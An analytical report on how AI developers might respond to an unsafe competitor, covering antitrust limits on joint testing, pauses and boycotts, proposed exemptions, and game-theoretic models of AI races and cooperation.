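Safety is not a complete defence in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. One of the experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case in doubting that officials may weigh safety against lost competition at all. Developers have a stronger defence if they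 argue that their cooperation improves competition, for instance by letting customers compare products that have all undergone the same test.

### From sharing tests to agreeing to pause

| Joint action | Legal risk | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Low | Publishing them for everyone |
| Sharing incident reports | Low to moderate | Removing prices, customers and release dates |
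| Common release standards | Moderate | Letting any company take part, and letting each one exceed the standard |
| Jointly refusing cloud services or chips to an unsafe developer | High | Giving suppliers the evidence and leaving each to decide alone |
| Agreeing to pause | Highest | A law that requires the pause |

Felstead thinks joint attack testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Tests of unreleased models need more care, because a rival that sees a model may be able to work out when it will go on sale.

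A common standard risks breaking competition law if it also limits how much safer a product can be. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI companies could break the law in the same way if they agreed not to use stricter filters than the standard required.

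The law on boycotts applies even when the product may be dangerous. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that an industry association had unfairly refused to approve its product, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case proceed, although the association's seal was supposed to certify safety. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) largely limited treating boycotts as automatically illegal to cases where the group has market power or controls something its rivals need. The largest cloud companies together probably fit that description.

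A coordinated pause is the hardest case because it directly restricts output. Felstead assesses the four versions of the scheme that *Coordinated Pausing* proposes and finds only a pause required by law clearly lawful. Voluntary pauses raise little concern if the companies have no understanding with each other, while a contract to pause could be illegal *per se*. Using a single auditor with objective tests would give the companies a better argument for being judged under the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

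Official encouragement doesn't make an agreement between competitors legal. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that even the officials' tacit approval would not have protected them. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 therefore doesn't by itself make a joint pause legal.

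OpenAI can stop competing with another project on its own, but assisting that project, as OpenAI's Charter promises, presumably requires the other company's consent. Felstead points out that a court might then see an agreement between rivals to restrict output.

### Asking a government to act against a competitor

Antitrust law in the United States allows companies to ask the government to act against a rival, even if they ask together and expect to profit. Lawyers call this rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies, partly through publicity that seemed to come from independent groups. The Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply to such campaigns. *Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to requests made to executive officials. The developer and two other companies could therefore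 jointly ask the Commerce Department to order the competitor's system off the market.

A "sham" petition loses this protection. Under *Professional Real Estate Investors* (1993), a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable company could expect it to succeed and the company bringing it wants to hurt a rival through the process itself, such as its cost and delay. Courts have applied similar reasoning to petitions to agencies. A report with genuine test results should be protected even if officials reject it.

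Courts may also consider a pattern of filings. In *California Motor Transport* (1972), trucking companies allegedly opposed rivals' licence applications with or without grounds. Critics make much the same complaint about the drug industry's petitions to the FDA.

The doctrine doesn't excuse deliberate lies to an agency deciding a particular case, and it doesn't protect against defamation claims. It also covers only appeals to government. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a private standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not protect them. Developers that wanted the Frontier Model Forum to condemn a rival's system would face the same problem.

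Companies also may not use a boycott to pressure officials. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Developers can jointly ask officials to ban an unsafe model, but they can't agree to stop doing business with its maker until officials do so.

The EU has no exact equivalent of the doctrine. Companies may lobby and complain, but a dominant company that misleads officials can break competition law. EU courts upheld such a finding against the drug company AstraZeneca, which had given patent offices misleading information to prolong protection for its ulcer medicine.

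### Missing guidance and proposed exemptions

American companies have no current official guidelines on cooperating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published some in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024, when the FTC told businesses to consult the statutes and past cases. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacements on 23 February 2026. In May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety specifically. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by mid-November, when several of the experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still asking for guidance.

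Felstead's 2025 paper and a shorter article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), argue that this uncertainty deters even legal cooperation. Suppose a joint safety project would save a company $2 million, but its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing $360 million in court. The expected loss of $3.6 million exceeds the saving, so the company may drop the project despite a 99% chance of avoiding that loss.

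Felstead suggests four remedies:

- **Change the law on joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already tells courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to actual losses, which would be $120 million in the earlier example. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.
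- **Copy the exemption for cybersecurity.** A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Congress could write a similar rule for dangerous AI models.
- **Restore the guidelines.** The old ones had "safety zones" for collaborations with a market share of 20% or less, or with at least three independent rival research efforts. Leading AI companies might not qualify, so new guidelines would need a zone for safety research. Guidelines don't bind private plaintiffs, however, and a later administration can withdraw them.
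- **Ask in advance.** A company can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department explains whether it would challenge a specific plan. Early in the Covid pandemic, the Department and the FTC aimed to answer urgent health requests within seven days.

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that, according to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would let companies share information and coordinate limited delays to address defined AI security risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the risks. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version.

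The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) describes the protection as a "targeted affirmative defense". A company could still be sued, and it would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. The summary emphasises foreign companies that copy American models, so a chatbot that encourages self-harm may well fall outside the bill.

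Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Tim Schnabel runs the Law Reform Institute, which was drafting a similar exemption in 2025. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By early December, no exemption for AI companies appeared to have become law.

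### How banks share their suspicions

Banks have had a legal shield for sharing information since 2001. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. It works as follows:

1. Each institution registers with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and names a contact.
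2. Before sharing anything, it checks that the other institution has registered too.
3. The two exchange what they know about the suspicious customer or payments.
4. Each keeps the information secure and uses it only for limited purposes, such as reporting a suspected crime or deciding whether to keep an account open.

An institution that follows these rules is protected from civil liability for sharing the information. Suppose a customer receives many small cash deposits at one bank and sends the money to a second bank, where it leaves the country the same day. Neither bank sees the whole scheme until they compare records.

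Several thousand institutions have registered, a minority of those eligible. Registration shows only that they are willing to share. They don't have to report each exchange to FinCEN, so nobody can count how often they share.

AI companies could use a similar rule to track an attacker who tries to get help with a biological weapon from several models in turn. But Section 314(b) covers suspicions about customers, and the developer's information is about a competitor. A new rule would have to protect sharing that information too, without letting companies spread damaging rumours about rivals. Banks share evidence but each decides for itself whether to drop the customer, and the new rule could work the same way.

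### Is antitrust law a real barrier or an excuse?

AI companies disagree about how much antitrust law holds them back. In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work.

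Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that the slowdown will make paid subscriptions less valuable. They will have to prove an agreement, because companies that independently announce similar plans have not conspired. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

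Critics doubt AI companies' motives for seeking an antitrust exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had sought a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that the combination would protect established companies from new rivals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

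The companies' conduct supports the critics on information sharing. Without an exemption, members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreaks under their 2025 agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why those tests covered only public models, but the companies' wish to protect their secrets would explain it equally well.

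The fear is more reasonable when companies agree to limit their products. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted. It closed the case the following year without taking action, but by then the companies had spent months under investigation.

Antitrust law is therefore a barrier to a joint pause or boycott, but it is a poor excuse for failing to warn a competitor about a jailbreak. The agencies could remove most of that excuse without Congress by issuing clear guidance on sharing tests and incidents. Most of the experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, and several preferred guidance or review letters. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), expects the Senate bill to have a similar effect,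 because companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". A developer that wants a pause would do better to ask Congress for a law that binds every company, because it can lawfully make that request with its rivals.

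## How does each choice change what other developers do?

When the developer responds to one unsafe system, other companies learn how it is likely to respond to the next. They may weaken their own safeguards if they see the competitor lose nothing by having weak ones, and they may make false accusations themselves if they see one succeed. Researchers have built simple models of AI races that help predict these reactions, though none describes exactly this situation.

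### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

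Suppose a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.9 and scores 0.6. It loses to a weaker team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.7. The chance of disaster is then 50%, but it would have been 10% if the stronger team had won.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

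A team that slightly lowers its safety level is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster when it would have won anyway. A team with many rivals would seldom have won without the cut, so it has less to lose by making it. The model assumes that teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and each capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *µ*, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*) or 1, whichever is lower, where *e* is enmity. The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

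| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up. If every team knows everyone's capability, a leader with a narrow lead has to take risks too. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team could gain by cutting precautions to overtake it.

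Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Halving it cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. If *µ* is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

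These results depend on the strong assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, each team chooses its safety level only once, and nobody punishes a careless team. The model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause harm, so it suits a final race to a very powerful AI better than a market where several faulty chatbots injure people at the same time.

In this model, the dangerous information is about how capable competitors are. A report that a competitor's filter has a flaw gives other companies little reason to speed up, but evidence that the competitor is six months ahead might give them one. The developer should therefore leave such evidence out of a public warning unless readers need it to judge the danger.

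### What makes companies cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies would keep investing in safety despite competition. By "cooperation" they mean that each company maintains an acceptable level of safety, while still competing on everything else. They identify five factors that make this more likely:

- **High trust:** each company expects the others to be careful.
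- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses little if others are careless. OpenAI gives the example of EU rules that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder. A manufacturer that kept using lead couldn't sell in the EU, so it was little threat to those that switched.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by being careless while others are careful. A maker of USB connectors, for instance, has no reason to ignore the standard, because its connectors wouldn't fit most devices.
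- **Shared downside:** all of them lose a lot if everyone is careless, for example because a disaster turns the public against the whole industry.

A company that sees a rival being careful has more reason to be careful itself, and its caution then reassures the rival. Carelessness can spread the same way, as each company loses trust in the other.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make safety failures expensive for the company responsible. They concede that being first may matter less in AI than their analysis assumes, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. If so, developers are under less pressure to cut corners.

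### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep their safeguards or lower them, and score the results in points.

| | B keeps | B lowers |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A lowers** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 2 each |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping its safeguards. A expects 4*p* points from keeping its own and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from lowering them. A does better by keeping them only if *p* is above 2/3. Both companies would like everyone to keep their safeguards, but if A is only 60% sure that B will, it expects 2.4 points from keeping its own and 2.6 from lowering them.

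Changing any one payoff by one point in favor of keeping reduces the required trust from 2/3 to 1/2. Each company could get 5 points when both keep, a company could get 1 for keeping alone or 2 for lowering alone, or each could get 1 when both lower. If lowering always brings a 1-point penalty, the last two changes happen together and the required trust falls to 1/3. If the penalty is only 50% likely, the required trust is 1/2.

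If the gain from lowering alone rises from 3 to 5, lowering is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from keeping safeguards even if A is certain that B will keep its own. This version is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it. With a penalty of 1 for lowering, keeping is only as good as lowering, and only if A is certain of B. With a penalty of 1.5, A needs to be 50% sure of B, and with any penalty above 2, keeping is always better.

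The right response therefore depends on what the competitor thinks it can gain. Reassurance may be enough for a company that lowers its safeguards only because it fears others will. Deterring a company that expects to gain a lot from being the only one to lower them requires penalizing it or reducing that gain.

### What others learn from each choice

| Choice | A careless company may learn that | A careful company may learn that | A company tempted to accuse falsely may learn that |
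|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | it can ignore warnings that have no deadline | it will hear about its flaws before its customers do | there is little to gain when nobody else hears |
| Report to a government | weak safeguards can bring a penalty | strong safeguards may not protect it from a mistaken order | accusations pay if officials restrict first and check later |
| Public statement | failings that outsiders can see cost it customers | critics may use its openness against it | accusations pay if few people notice the correction |
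| Lowered safeguards | others will follow it down | nobody will match its caution | claiming that a rival is unsafe gives it an excuse to cut costs |
| Pause | it has time to catch up | a rival may be willing to slow down too | a false alarm might stop a rival |
| Assistance | someone else will pay for the fix | admitting a flaw can bring help | there is little to gain, unless helping reveals a rival's secrets |

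**Private warnings** change the payoffs only if the developer follows up when the competitor ignores them. Other developers learn to ignore warnings from a developer that never follows up. If the competitor sees a 50% chance that ignoring the warning will lead the developer to do something that reduces the competitor's payoff by 1 point, such as reporting it, the trust needed in the first game falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

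**Reports** deter carelessness only to the extent that officials treat careless companies worse than careful ones. Suppose a company loses 1 point each time it is reported. In the earlier example of false reports, companies reported 90% of unsafe systems and 30% of safe ones. A company then loses 0.9 points on average if it lowers safeguards and 0.3 if it keeps them, so the effective penalty for lowering them is 0.6 and the required trust is 47%. If an outside evaluator first checks the reports, with the error rates in that example, the average losses become 0.81 and 0.03, the penalty rises to 0.78, and the required trust falls to 41%. Checking reports before acting on them therefore protects careful companies and also deters carelessness more strongly.

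**Public statements** can reduce what a careless company gains, because customers may leave. But hostile statements may increase enmity. In the Armstrong model, enmity makes teams take more risks. Askell and colleagues warn that needlessly adversarial talk about AI development can become self-fulfilling.

**Lowering safeguards** in response to a competitor is the choice most likely to start a downward spiral. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people react to an unsafe rival by analysing 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

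Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent did, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This suggests that a competitor may respond more to evidence that its rivals are careful than to a higher estimate of the danger.

That evidence is tentative because Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The game also rewarded risk heavily. The unsafe option earned 1.4 points more than the safe one in every round, whatever the opponent did, according to the payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the game to more players.

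**Pausing** alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies as AI increasingly automates its own development. Each company puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, and together they face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is a starting assumption taken from a scenario, not an estimate.

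If one of the three companies almost stops this research, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule makes all three almost stop, the risk falls to 6%. Acting alone therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule does. The other two keep racing because each wants the commercial prize and counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

A pause is more useful if it leads others to pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high, they can sustain a safe pace, and racing regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, either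 outcome is possible, and a company that slows down gains little unless it expects the other to do the same.

Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to maintain, because a company that can hide new AI models internally for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the Armstrong model, knowing more about rivals instead raises the risk, because teams choose only once and can't react to what they learn. AI companies can react, so the Fudenberg and Koh model is a better guide to whether a pause will hold. It supports putting independent evaluators inside every leading company.

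**Assistance** makes it easier for companies to be cautious, but they may use some of the extra safety to go faster. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25% more productive at every company. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. About three-quarters of the benefit remains, so helping is still worthwhile.

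Gan also finds that companies would slow down if they all published their discoveries about capability immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals and considers only the danger of AI that pursues the wrong goals. In practice, publishing these discoveries could also help people who want to misuse the technology.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

After researchers at rival developers criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, xAI published one, but Grok 4.5 was still easy to jailbreak a year later. Customers can see whether a card exists but can't easily judge safeguards, so the criticism gave xAI more reason to publish a card than to improve its safeguards.

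OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face break-in seems to have encouraged other developers to be open, as Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar cases. But Anthropic's openness brought calls for an investigation, which Google avoided for weeks by staying quiet.

Other companies could conclude from this that they are better off hiding incidents. Suppose disclosing an incident does a company 1 unit of harm, while hiding it does 3 units if the truth comes out and none otherwise. Hiding then does the company less harm on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 1/3. Officials could change that by treating prompt disclosure more leniently, or by using audits to make discovery more likely.

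The order against Fable 5 penalised Anthropic, the company with the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Careful companies could reasonably conclude that strong safeguards won't protect them from such an order. The case does less to encourage false accusations, because the order also hurt Amazon. But a company without Amazon's ties to Anthropic would have benefited from almost three weeks without a major rival product.

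OpenAI's two training pauses don't appear to have led any rival to stop. Other leading companies quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but they gave up little by doing so.

Under the accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September, each company is supposed to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

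Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties or limits on speed and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. The accord would therefore barely change the payoffs in the two-company game. It could still build trust, but only if companies let their rivals see the results.

### Where the models fail

Cooperation is harder in a larger group than the two-company game suggests because, as with a joint pause, each extra rival might not keep its word. If a company has five rivals who decide independently, and needs to be 2/3 sure that all of them will keep their safeguards, it must be about 92% sure of each one. In Gan's model, companies also race harder as their number grows. Two companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in the maximum of 95%.

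Real companies also disagree about what is dangerous. In the game, both players know what counts as lowering safeguards and can see when it happens. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a real company may reduce safety without realising it, and that its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

Misunderstandings alone can lead developers to keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose a developer reviews a careful competitor every three months and wrongly judges it careless 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 57%, so a developer that lowered its own safeguards after the first bad result would probably do so needlessly within that time. If it waited for two bad results in a row, the chance of lowering them by mistake would fall to about 6%.

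Uncertainty may not make companies or countries more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that those that see coming second as infinitely bad will remove safeguards to go faster, even though standard theory favours delay when an investment is irreversible and might go badly wrong.

The two-company game's biggest omission is governments. Its penalty is certain and applies only to companies that lower their safeguards, but real officials may act late, punish the wrong company or want the race to continue. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want anything "to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). A competitor that expects this attitude to protect it has less to fear from being reported to the US government.

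Governments can also be players in the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead them to stop. If both stop, the leading country's chance of winning in the model depends on its lead divided by the uncertainty about the technology. With a lead of 1, the chance is 88% if the uncertainty is 0.5 and 62% if it is 2. A government that is less sure its lead will last may be more willing to negotiate and to penalise an unsafe company at home.
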